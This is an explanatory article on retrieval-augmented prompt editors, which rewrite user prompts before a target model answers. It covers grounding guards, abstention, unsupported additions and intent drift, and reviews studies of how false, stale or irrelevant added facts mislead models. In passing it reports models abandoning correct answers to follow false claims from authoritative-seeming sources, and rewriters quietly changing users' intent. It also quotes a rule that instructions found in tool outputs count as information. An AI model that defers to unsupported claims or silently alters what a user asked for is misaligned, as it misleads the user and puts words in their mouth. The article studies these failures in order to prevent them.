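# Grounding guards and abstention in retrieval-augmented prompt editing

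## What is a prompt editor, and when is an added fact unsupported?

A prompt editor is a component that changes or adds to a user's prompt before a language model, called the target model, answers it. The target model works from the edited text instead of the user's original. The editor is usually also a language model, with its own instructions or training.

Prompt editors exist because people write short prompts that leave out much of what they mean. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026), a language model rewrote image prompts whose content the image model would otherwise have to infer, and the share of requirements that the pictures met rose from 37.7% to 50.8%. ChatGPT's deep research mode, which compiles long reports from many sources, also has an editor. According to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide, an intermediate model turns the user's request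 and any clarifications into a more detailed prompt for the model that does the research.

An editor that adds detail can add the wrong detail. One of the image prompts was "a cherry tree in winter", and the rewrite added bare branches, light snow and possibly an overcast sky. The season implies the bare branches but not the snow, since many winters have none. In a picture, the guess does little harm and may be what the user wanted. It is riskier when the prompt is a question with a right answer, because the target model may base its answer on it.

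### The stages of an editor

Suppose a user types "Is the ferry running tomorrow?" into an assistant that can search the web and the user's own files. Tomorrow is a Sunday in winter.

The editor first decides whether to edit the prompt at all. If the prompt already named the route and the date, the editor should pass it on unchanged. This prompt doesn't specify which ferry, so the editor retrieves evidence, meaning passages, database entries or user history that it can use to check an added fact. The search finds a booking for the crossing from Northport to Gull Island and the operator's timetable page, which lists no Sunday sailings in winter.

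Next, the editor uses a language model to draft some facts, and nothing forces the model to stay within what the search found. Suppose it drafts three: the route is Northport to Gull Island, there are no Sunday sailings in winter, and a strike has stopped all sailings this weekend. The strike is an unsupported addition because neither the prompt nor the evidence contains it.

A grounding guard then checks the drafted facts and removes or blocks any that the evidence does not support. It may score each fact and compare the score with a confidence threshold, the level a fact must reach before the editor adds it. How well this works depends on calibration, the match between the system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the guard lets the unsupported strike through, this is a miss. If it rejects the timetable fact, which the evidence does support, this is a false rejection.

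Last, the editor adds any remaining facts to the prompt or abstains. Abstention is an explicit decision to add nothing, which designers represent as NONE, an empty string or a special token. An editor can learn to abstain from abstain targets, which are training examples in which the correct output adds nothing. This training can also lead to over-abstention, where the editor adds nothing even though a supported, useful fact was available.

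The sequence is a composite, and neither of the two closest systems has every part of it. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor for small on-device models with a rule for skipping good prompts, a fact-drafting model that can output NONE, and a guard, but it leaves retrieval-backed components to future work. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a query rewriter for video search that reads the user's history, but one model decides whether to rewrite and drafts the rewrite in a single step, with no separate guard afterward.

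### How this differs from ordinary retrieval and from search rewriting

The retrieval step resembles the one in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as retrieving evidence for a query and having the model answer from both. By default, the system puts the retrieved passages and the query together in the target model's prompt, often with a label on the passages. Shim and colleagues' test prompts, for instance, put reference text under the word "Knowledge" and the user's question under "Question". The target model can use these labels to tell what the user wrote from what the system found.

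A prompt editor can blur that line. The target model may receive a sentence that the editor wrote, placed inside the user's message with no label. Some deployed products are also hard to classify. Microsoft describes its 365 Copilot as "grounding" the user's prompt with content from files and other sources, then sending this grounded prompt to the model, so the retrieved material counts as part of the prompt.

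OpenAI gives sample instructions to developers who want their own rewriting step. Under these instructions, the editor must write in the first person, as the user. It must not invent details the user did not give, and must describe anything missing as open-ended. The rule against inventing details matters more when the editor writes as the user, because the target model then has no way to distinguish an invented preference from a real one.

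An invented preference may also carry the force of an instruction. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives user instructions their own level of authority. An editor that adds "dairy-free" to a recipe request has therefore given an order in the user's name. Text left in quotation marks, an attachment or a tool's output has less authority. Models should treat any instructions found there as information rather than follow them, according to the first Model Spec (2024), as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

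A labeled fact can still mislead the target model if it is false, whether it is presented as the user's own claim or under a heading that makes it look credible. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models could answer correctly, added a claim backing a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it seemed to come from a credible outside source.

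Search engines and RAG systems also rewrite queries purely to find better documents, and an invented fact matters less there. HyDE, one of the methods that Tang and colleagues survey, generates a hypothetical answer and searches with it, on the assumption that a document looks more like an answer than like a question. The hypothetical answer need not be right, because it is used only to find real documents. Tang and colleagues point out, however, that the retriever will match generated text whether or not the collection supports it, which can weaken the final answer without leaving any sign of the cause. Still, HyDE keeps the invented text out of the target model's prompt, while a prompt editor would put it there.

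### Supported, true, relevant, faithful

An added fact can be judged by four criteria. It is supported, or grounded, if the evidence states or entails it. It is true if it matches the world, relevant if it bears on the answer, and faithful if it leaves the user's request unchanged. A fact can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others, as some possible additions to the ferry question show.

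| Drafted addition | Supported | True | Relevant | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The route is Northport to Gull Island." The booking gives this route. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "There are no Sunday sailings." The timetable page lists none, but the operator added one last week. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "The ferry stops in high winds." It does, but nothing in the evidence mentions it. | no | yes | yes | yes |
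| "The operator began service in 1954." Its website gives the date. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Last month I asked how to get a refund for a cancelled sailing." The chat history shows this, but it turns the answer towards refunds. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "A strike has stopped all sailings." The editor made this up. | no | no | yes | yes |

Some of these entries are arguable, especially those for relevance. A grounding guard uses only the "supported" column, so it will pass the outdated timetable, the founding date and the line about refunds, but block the remark about high winds, which is true and useful.

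A guard can be right to block a true fact, because it has no way to know that the fact is true. Shapira and colleagues face the same problem when they ask whether a model was right to change its answer. They judge the change by the support available at the time, not by whether the answer turned out to be correct. They note that credible evidence can point to the wrong answer and that an unsupported claim can happen to be correct. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models rewrote patients' accounts of their illness in a more clinical style and filled gaps with invented values. Twelve percent of the invented values matched the original case, which came from a set of medical exam questions. A guard that let all the invented values through to keep the matching ones would admit about seven mismatches for every match.

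### The crepe cake example

WeFair gives the distinction between support and faithfulness a formal shape. It is a search rewriter, so evidence from it comes from a related task, but its definitions carry over to prompt editing almost unchanged. Let *q* be the user's query and *c* the context available when the user sends it, such as recent searches and viewed videos. The rewriter receives the pair *x* = (*c*, *q*). It outputs either a rewritten query *q̂* or a preservation marker, ⊥, which means that the system keeps only the original query. Ren and colleagues define two errors:

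- Hallucination: *q̂* introduces additional information that *x* does not support.
- Intent drift: *q̂* changes or adds information that *c* supports but that differs from the user's immediate needs.

Hallucination in this sense means adding something that *x* does not support. Because *x* includes the query, anything the user typed counts as support. Intent drift applies only to supported rewrites, so no single rewrite can count as both errors. Neither definition depends on truth, so a rewriter that faithfully repeats something false from the user's history commits no error here.

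In the worked example, a user searches for "crepe cake". The user's recent searches were for videos of people eating cake, while their older history contains recipe tutorials. The user's later actions confirmed that they wanted eating videos.

The rewrite "crepe cake eating videos" is supported and wanted. "How to make crepe cake" is also supported, by the old recipe tutorials, and stays on topic, but it is intent drift because it switches the task from watching to cooking. "Dairy-free crepe cake recipe" is a hallucination because it adds a restriction that nothing in the context mentions. It also changes the task, but under the definitions it counts only as a hallucination, so a measured drift rate leaves out any drift that occurs with an invented detail.

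Leaving the query as "crepe cake" introduces no hallucination or drift, but it is still a failure because this query needed a rewrite. A rewriter that never changed anything would score zero on both errors. Ren and colleagues therefore also measure how often the system rewrites successfully when it should, and how often it correctly leaves a query alone.

In this scheme, the rewriter cannot see what the user did next, unlike the judge that scores its rewrites. During editing, a guard can check whether the available evidence supports an added detail, but it can only estimate what the user wants. Ren and colleagues narrow this gap when they screen human reformulations for training. They require the context to justify linking the added detail to the current query. They reject a detail based only on an isolated mention or a broad past interest, which would presumably rule out one based on old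 recipe tutorials.

In live use, it can be hard to tell whether an added fact is supported. For the query "Hangzhou Foreign Languages School", WeFair added "recruitment" because the user had recently watched hiring notices from other employers. Ren and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is debatable whether notices from other employers support a claim about this search. Another rewrite turned "education account" into "Education Bureau video account" for a user who had been searching for a particular city's bureau. The added words were supported and matched what the user wanted, but the rewrite left out the city. The account the user wanted filled the top two places under the comparison system but was not in the first six after the rewrite.

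Adding nothing is a usable default in all these cases because the target model still answers the question as the user typed it. A question-answering system that abstains, by contrast, leaves the user without an answer. Shim and colleagues rely on this difference in POaaS, which they designed to miss a small improvement rather than risk an unnecessary edit. Abstaining forgoes whatever the edit would have improved, which varies a great deal. A prompt that was already clear loses nothing, but a target model that receives only "Is the ferry running tomorrow?" must ask which ferry or guess.

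## How do editors come to add unsupported facts, and how often?

An editor that works silently between the user and the target model cannot ask the user to clarify a vague prompt, so it must either pass the prompt on unchanged or guess what the user meant. Guessing is the most obvious source of unsupported additions, but the editor's model may also write from memory, use the wrong retrieved passage, distort the right one, or have learned in training to add too much.

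### Prompts too vague to improve without a guess

*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prompt that consists of the words "Ruleta Casino". The user might want the rules of roulette, the odds, code for a game or somewhere to play. An editor can hardly improve the prompt without naming at least one of these, and so adding something the user did not say.

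Guesses of this kind tend towards the most popular reading. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, in which language models add text to search queries. They took queries with at least four possible readings and ranked the readings by Wikipedia page views. The added text usually helped, or at least did not harm, a search engine's ability to find documents for the most popular readings, but it worked less well for rarer ones. If several islands are called Gull Island, an editor that has no booking to check will probably pick the best known, which adds a wrong fact to the prompt of anyone travelling to a different one.

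User history can help a rewriter tell which meaning of a query the user intends. *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting in Video Search* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes WeWrite, an earlier rewriter for the same video search as WeFair. "Guang Liang" is both a singer and a brand of liquor, and a user's recent videos can show which one they mean. But a history of entertainment videos has no bearing on what a user needs when they search for "air fryer", and Cheng and colleagues say a rewriter should do nothing in that case.

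### What rewriters assume in real conversations

Sarkar and colleagues studied how often a prompt editor has to guess. From WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT, they selected English conversations in which the user showed dissatisfaction with an answer. They kept the 4,927 that fell into the five most common combinations of topic and purpose, such as software questions and creative writing. For each conversation, they gave a rewriter the prompt that had led to the unsatisfactory answer, along with the conversation up to that point.

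The rewriter first classified the prompt as needing no, some or heavy modification. Unless it chose "no modification", it then proposed one or more rewrites. It was instructed to keep the user's intent. For each rewrite, it indicated whether it had added information found in neither the prompt nor the conversation. If it had, it listed the assumptions behind the rewrite and rated each one high, medium or low for salience (how much it matters to the rewrite) and for plausibility (how likely it is to be true of this user).

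A chatbot then answered the rewritten prompt. GPT-4o compared the new answer with the one in the log and counted a win when it judged the new answer better.

| Rewriter | Chatbot | Wins for the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | gpt-4o | 79.6% |
| llama-3-8B | llama-3-8B | 36.5% |
| llama-3-8B | gpt-4o | 58.9% |
| Ministral-3B | Ministral-3B | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3B | gpt-4o | 66.8% |

Small models appear to rewrite prompts poorly when they also have to answer them, and much better when gpt-4o answers instead. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement comes from gpt-4o being a stronger chatbot. They report no run in which the same chatbot generated a new answer to the original prompt, so the table does not show how much the rewriting contributed.

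Five of the researchers also read 100 of the rewrites, with at least two people rating each. They judged that 74% kept the user's intent strongly, 21% kept it somewhat and 5% kept it less than that. They found assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations, and rated the assumptions "very" plausible in about 48 of those (65%). The number of conversations with assumptions may be an undercount, because the raters' printed instructions were to look for assumptions only where the rewrite had changed the intent.

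These assumptions are unsupported, even if they are plausible. The rewriter was supposed to list only information that was missing from both the prompt and the conversation, so its list is a record of unsupported additions. One rewrite assumed that the user had Excel 2016, and another that the user wanted results in a pandas DataFrame, a table format for Python. Many people have Excel 2016, but nothing in the conversation showed that this user did. The plausibility grades did not filter out assumptions either, since the rewriter was not told to drop those it graded low.

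A better-rated answer also doesn't show that the assumption behind it was true, because neither GPT-4o nor the human raters could check with the original user. GPT-4o also saw each answer next to the prompt that had produced it, so an answer could earn credit for meeting a requirement that the rewriter had invented. The raters found no clear link between how plausible an assumption was and whether the new answer won, although the paper's conclusion mentions such a link.

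The Excel and pandas assumptions both come from rewrites that lost. The published examples from winning rewrites include assumptions that the user wanted a step-by-step guide or a story continued in the same style. There are too few examples to prove anything, but a wrong guess about the form of an answer probably does less harm than a wrong guess about the user's software.

Rewrites that kept the intent mostly tidied the structure or shortened the wording. In the software prompts whose intent was preserved least well, the rewriter was often trying to make the prompt more specific or spell out its goal, which requires adding something. But most of the rewrites that lost the intent came from requests to write explicit or inappropriate material, which the rewriter made more respectable.

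More context seems to reduce the guesswork. With gpt-4o-mini as both rewriter and chatbot, rewrites won 68% of the time in conversations of fewer than five turns and 81% in longer ones. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that a model should ask a follow-up question early in a conversation instead of guessing.

### Facts from the model's own weights

An editor without retrieval can draw only on its weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. The fact-drafting model in POaaS works this way, writing up to three short factual statements about the prompt's subject. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned it on text derived from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database of structured facts.

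Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *CPR*, present an earlier editor that also relies on memory. A small language model corrects the user's prompt, generates several descriptions to go with it, and keeps the ones with the lowest perplexity. For a description *d* of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), the perplexity is

PPL(*d*) = exp[ −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ⱼ | *w*ⱼ₋₁) ]

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given what came before. A low score means that the model found the text easy to predict. It does not mean that the text is true, and a common misconception can easily score better than an unusual fact.

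Shim, Ju and colleagues had another model score the descriptions for relevance and coherence. Their best version scored about 80 out of 100 on relevance and 82 on coherence, but a fluent falsehood on the right subject could score well on both. They also report that prompts edited by CPR beat the originals more than 90% of the time with the best models, but this doesn't measure how many of the added descriptions were false. Natural language inference, which tests whether one text entails another, could check this directly. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) uses it to compare documents that a model has written for search with known evidence.

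What a model adds from memory is least reliable when it doesn't know the answer to the question. Abe and colleagues asked each model the user's question directly to see whether it could answer, then had it expand the question for a search engine. In one test on web queries, adding a short pseudo-answer written by Llama-3-8B to each query raised the ranking score by 4.0 points when the model knew the answer, but lowered it by 1.1 points when it did not. Rewording the question instead barely changed the score for queries the model could not answer.

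Names seem to be part of the problem. The answer to a "who" or "what" question often contains a proper noun, and a wrong one can make the search retrieve the wrong documents. "How" questions were affected less, since their answers rarely depend on a name. The models in this study, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, are several generations old. Newer models contain much more factual knowledge, but no model's weights can include changes made after its training, such as a recent timetable update.

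### Wrong or merely similar passages

Retrieval gives the editor something to check its facts against, but a search engine finds text that resembles the query, and that text may be about something else. Ren and colleagues give the example of a WeChat user who searched for "anggwe" after reading articles from "Angew. Chem. Int. Ed.", a chemistry journal. The comparison system's top three results were all videos about Engwe, an electric bike brand. WeFair used the user's reading history to correct the query to "angew", but its third result was still a bike video.

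A prompt editor that relied on the first set of results might tell the target model, without evidence, that the user was asking about electric bikes. A more careful editor might add only that Engwe makes electric bikes. The retrieved videos support that claim, so a grounding guard would accept it.

Search often misses the right passage. Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Answers*, examined a standard RAG system that answered questions about government documents. In 48% of its failures, the passage with the answer was not among the top results, but the system still received a full set of passages. An editor in that position should abstain, but it has plenty of related text to draft from.

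When a query and its first search results are both poor, a rewriter that uses those results can drift further from the user's meaning than one that works without them, according to a review of earlier work on search in *When More Reformulations Hurt* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2026).

### Claims that change in the retelling

An editor can also start from the right material and change its meaning, even when each rewrite looks like a reasonable paraphrase of the one before. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user who had left a company three years earlier asked whether they could still recover their housing fund contributions. The system turned this into a search for the time limits on withdrawing money from the fund, and then for the conditions under which former employees can withdraw it. By the second rewrite, the system had dropped the three years and replaced recovering contributions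 with withdrawing savings.

These small changes lowered scores on the two easiest of four question levels. The system that rewrote its own searches scored 86.5 and 86.0, while a single search with the user's wording scored 89.5 and 88.5. When Lin and colleagues made the system also search with the original question, its scores rose to 90.0 and 89.5.

Combining two passages can create a claim that neither contains. In the ferry example, an editor might combine the booking and the timetable into "my Sunday sailing has been cancelled". But the booking may be for a different day, and a timetable with no Sunday service does not show that a sailing was cancelled. A guard that looked for matching words could miss the error because most of the sentence's words appear in the evidence.

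### Rewards for adding more

Some editors add too much because their training rewarded it. WeWrite's final stage of training compares each rewrite with the query that the user typed next. The similarity score, *S*, measures how many words the two have in common in the same order. If *S* is below a threshold, the rewrite simply earns *S*. Above the threshold, it earns

1 + α · clip(log(*qv* + 1))

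where *qv* is the number of times people have searched for that exact query, clip keeps the bonus within fixed limits, and α sets its size.

Cheng and colleagues included the bonus because a correct but unusual query may match nothing in the search index. The bonus raised the accuracy of the rewrites from 56.4% to 58.3%. But once a rewrite has passed the threshold, its bonus depends only on popularity. A rewrite with an extra word that the user never intended can still pass, and it will get a larger bonus than the exact query if more people search for it.

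Ren and colleagues tested the effect of such rewards more directly. They first rewarded a rewrite only if it exactly matched the user's own reformulation, and the resulting model correctly left alone 55% of the queries that needed no rewrite. When they added a bonus for rewrites that retrieved videos the user went on to watch, the figure fell to 16%. A bonus for partial similarity to the user's reformulation lowered it to 14%, so engagement is not the only reward that leads to needless rewrites. Presumably any partial credit for a rewrite encourages the model to rewrite more often.

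### How often it happens

Ren and colleagues come closest to measuring how often an editor adds unsupported information, in a comparison of rewriters for video search, a related task. Of the 19,696 test queries, 12,528 needed a rewrite and 7,168 did not. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged the rewrites. The comparison included AWHCP, a rewriter originally built for online shopping.

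| Rewriter | Unsupported additions | Intent drift | Rewrote when needed | Left alone when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.78% | 4.16% | 76.50% | 54.02% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.67% | 4.28% | 80.72% | 44.42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 1.92% | 6.13% | 61.13% | 62.95% |
| WeFair-2B | 2.43% | 5.36% | 94.51% | 53.35% |
| WeWrite-2B | 6.39% | 16.45% | 95.79% | 10.04% |
| AWHCP-8B | 6.70% | 13.34% | 94.64% | 13.39% |
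| AWHCP-2B | 7.28% | 14.88% | 97.32% | 4.46% |

Intent drift was more common than unsupported additions for every rewriter, usually by a factor of two to five. A perfect grounding guard would therefore have removed the unsupported additions but not the more common intent drift.

The two error rates cover only the 12,528 queries that needed a rewrite. AWHCP-2B also rewrote about 6,850 of the 7,168 queries that it should have left alone. These make up more than a third of all its rewrites, but its 7.28% error rate excludes them. Some of those queries were in the test because the user's history did not support adding any detail, so unsupported additions may well have been more common among these rewrites. The share of the whole test set to which AWHCP-2B made unsupported additions is therefore between about 5%, if none of the excluded rewrites contained one, and 39%, if all of them did. The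 same calculation gives 0.5% to 17% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The rates in the table are also shares of all the queries that needed a rewrite, including those the rewriter left unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning has a lower rate of unsupported additions than WeFair-2B, but it attempted far fewer rewrites. Of the rewrites each model made for these queries, 3.1% of Qwen's and 2.6% of WeFair-2B's contained unsupported additions.

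The judge may also have made mistakes. Ren and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers on 500 of Gemini's responses and found 96.6% agreement. But Gemini had the lowest rate of unsupported additions, so a random sample of that size would contain only two or three such additions among the queries that count towards the rate. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge spots them.

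The figures for WeWrite and AWHCP come from versions that WeFair trained itself. For AWHCP, WeFair had to replace the shopping data and the original feedback sources, so the results may not reflect how the original performs in a shop.

*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting on question answering. Its results fit the same pattern, though it did not measure invented facts directly. GPT-4o rewrote questions in one of five fixed ways before another version of GPT-4o answered them. Average accuracy was 68.1% without rewriting, 68.2% with either paraphrasing or simplifying, and 65.8% when the rewrite added definitions of the question's terms. Accuracy was lowest, at 61.9%, when GPT-4o was instructed to add relevant entities and attributes.

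Invented details may have caused that drop, but Cho and colleagues scored only the answers, so the rewrites may have done harm in some other way, such as by changing the question. They also chose test questions that were sensitive to wording. GPT-4o could answer each one in its original form but got one to three of five reworded versions wrong, so the size of the drop may be different for ordinary prompts.

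## What do false, stale or irrelevant additions do to the answer?

How sure an editor should be before it adds a fact depends on how much harm a wrong one would do to the answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that target models often fail to spot and ignore bad additions, which is why an editor needs a guard. The researchers put the bad text into the prompts themselves, so the results show what a target model does with a bad addition, not how often an editor makes one.

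### False facts

A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, created such conflicts for five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a convincing article supporting a plausible wrong answer. One question describes a patient with a stab wound who needs fluid drained from around the heart, and the article argues for draining the space around the lungs instead.

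When the article came before the question, the models gave the article's wrong answer more than half the time. Only about a third of their responses mentioned any conflict. The psychology articles misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. In a second experiment, the models used the articles in realistic tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible articles but only about a quarter of the most plausible. This is a problem for prompt editing, because a language model writes its additions to fit the prompt, and they usually sound plausible.

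These models had correct knowledge to set against the article, but a target model has none about a user's booking or next week's timetable. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) covers a similar case, in which a model's only source is a memory that several agents share. When the memory was empty, the model declined to answer in all 1,551 tests. But when the memory held one false statement and nothing to contradict it, models from four families repeated it as fact in 97% to 99% of tests.

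An editor can also build a false premise into the question, for example by asking how to reach Gull Island "now that the strike has stopped all sailings". *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one deployed on-device model made up an answer to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, while three comparable models did so for roughly 7% to 26%. The same invented fact could therefore lead to made-up answers far more often with one small target model than with another.

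Some false facts are also more persuasive than others. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how twelve models changed their answers when a tool or a user proposed one. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that a model gives to answer *y* beforehand, and *p*(*y*) the probability afterwards. They describe the change as

*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^*w* · exp(φ(*y*))

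where φ is zero for every answer except the proposed one, and so measures the push that the proposal gives. The exponent *w* is the weight that the model keeps on its earlier opinion. It would be 1 for an ideal reasoner, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models tested.

Because *w* is above zero, a wrong answer is more persuasive when the model already assigns it a higher probability. Kawada and Kellis found that a source whose errors resembled the model's own lowered accuracy more steeply than one that made random errors at the same rate. They did not test prompt editors, but an editor and a target model built on the same language model will probably share many mistakes. The editor's additions would then repeat the target's own errors while appearing to confirm them independently.

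Models can also adopt an error that they are able to recognise. On a set of logic problems, models correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, then adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. A designer therefore can't rely on the target model to catch errors that the guard misses.

### Stale facts

A timetable page that was right last month can pass every check against the evidence and still be wrong. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when a model sees an old fact next to its replacement. They used a benchmark of numbered statements in which a later statement replaces any earlier one that conflicts with it. For each of 74 questions with such a conflict, they built two prompts of four statements:

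- the latest fact and three unrelated statements
- the latest fact, the old fact and two of the same unrelated statements

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when the prompt contained only the latest fact. When the old fact was added, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3, even though both prompts stated that higher-numbered facts were newer. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the old value.

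The age of the fact may not be the only cause. In one example, *The Marriage of Figaro* is attributed to Pierre Beaumarchais in the old statement and to Thomas Kyd in the new one. Beaumarchais did write the play, so a model that picks him may be relying on its training rather than on the old statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that many of their old values match ordinary knowledge. The two causes can also mix in real use, since a model's training data often contains the old version of a fact. But both models are small and from one family, and the gap between them suggests that a stronger model might lose less.

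The experiment did not test prompts containing only the old fact, which is what a target model receives when the editor finds only an outdated page. The shared-memory benchmark gives some idea of the difference. When a false statement appeared alone, at least 97% of answers gave the false value. When it appeared with a true one, 15% gave only the false value and another 29% gave both. An editor therefore does the most harm when it finds only the outdated version, and if it finds both, it should add only the newer one.

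### True but irrelevant facts

A few unrelated facts may do no harm. In the experiment on stale facts, both models answered every question correctly even with three unrelated statements added. Longer additions were less safe. Of the 26 benchmark questions without a conflict, Qwen2.5 missed none with about four retrieved statements but missed three with about 34.

In those tests, the answer was always in the prompt. Irrelevant text may be more harmful when the model must answer from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study of six models in which, in more than 60% of cases, added context made the model abandon an answer it knew, whether or not the context was relevant. An example of irrelevant context would be a passage on medieval poetry before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*.

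Personal preferences cause a different problem because they can seem relevant when they are not. If a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, an assistant that applied the preference would suggest fast tracks. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave models a request and a stored preference, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. They also tried several preferences at once. The prompts explicitly reminded the models to judge whether each preference applied.

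| | Ignored one irrelevant preference | Let a preference dominate when it should | Ignored all of 3–8 irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 98% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 82% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 24% | 12% |

The larger models used relevant preferences well but were bad at leaving out irrelevant ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 fits this, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score on a single preference. None of the four models is current, so newer ones may do better.

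The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose works backwards from the user's wording. For a possible intent *i*, a request *q* and stored preferences *m*, it estimates

*P*(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) · *P*(*i* | *m*)

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone with that intent and those preferences would have typed this request. A person who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have asked for them, so a plain request for sleep music counts against applying the preference for drums. The method resolved about 80% of the failures observed in a commercial assistant. A prompt editor could make the same estimate before adding a preference, which would catch some intent drift that a grounding guard misses.

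### Too little evidence to answer

Added material can make a target model less likely to say that nobody knows or that the question needs clarifying, even when that is the best answer. The evidence comes from question answering with retrieval, a related task.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define added material as sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that material. The answer need not be true, so an outdated timetable can be sufficient context for a wrong answer. They found that when the context was insufficient, the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. But the best models were still right in 35% to 62% of such cases, partly because they could fill gaps from their own knowledge. A rule that made them decline whenever the context was insufficient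 would have lost those correct answers.

That study does not isolate the effect of adding the material. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) does, by running nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions concerned unknown facts, rested on false premises or left out essential information, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

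Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped by 33 points. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. For most models, then, search increased correct answers far more than it reduced correct refusals.

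When questions lacked necessary details, the models declined or asked for clarification only 28% of the time without search and 22% with it. For example, "Is the ferry running tomorrow?" leaves out the route. If an editor adds a timetable for the wrong one, the target model may be even less likely to ask which ferry the user means.

Models also declined to answer more often when the search results included negative evidence, such as a passage explaining that the answer is unknown. So if an editor finds no Sunday information for the right route, it might do better to report that than to add the nearest timetable it can find.

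### Does it matter who seems to have supplied the fact?

Merging a fact into the user's message removes the record of where it came from, so the target model cannot weigh it by its source. The model also has no reason to warn the user that a timetable, for example, may be out of date, because the user appears to have supplied it. A false fact may therefore do more harm in the user's text than in a labelled source.

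No study appears to have directly tested whether a target model responds differently to the same editor-written fact when it is merged into the user's message than when it is in a block marked as the system's addition. The nearest experiments vary either the stated source of a claim or its position, and their results are mixed.

The stated source of a false addition can greatly affect how often a model accepts it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. When the note credited the answer to "the verified source", seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right without it. The same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert had less effect on most of them. Neither attribution swayed Gemini-3.1-Pro.

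This fits the ranking that Shapira and colleagues found, which put credible sources ahead of the user and the user ahead of a neutral third party. In another of their tests, the user and a professor each backed a different wrong answer, and models that changed their answer followed the professor more often. Merging a fact into the user's text therefore probably gives it more weight than a neutral label would, but less than a label presenting it as credible would.

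Evidence about position alone gives less support to the idea that merging is worse. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared putting a false paragraph in the same user message as the question with putting it in a separate user message before the question. The separate message misled all six models more often, usually by 5 to 8 percentage points. But both versions appeared to come from the user, so the experiment tested separation without a change of source. Five of the six models were also more easily misled by a user message than by one in the assistant's role.

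*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) compared a false record given as plain text in the user's message with the same record given as a tool result. Claude Opus 5 had to report the colour code of an invented item or abstain, and the record gave the wrong code. The model adopted that code in 60 of 60 trials with plain text and in 57 of 60 with a tool result. Both rates were so close to the maximum that the experiment could hardly have shown a difference between the channels. Because the item was invented, the model also had no prior knowledge that could conflict with the record.

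### A separate block for added facts

The usual remedy is to leave the user's words unchanged and put the additions in a separate block, marked as the system's work. For the ferry question, the block might have the heading "Added by the system from a web search, not written by the user" and contain the timetable entry, the address of the page and the date the operator last updated it.

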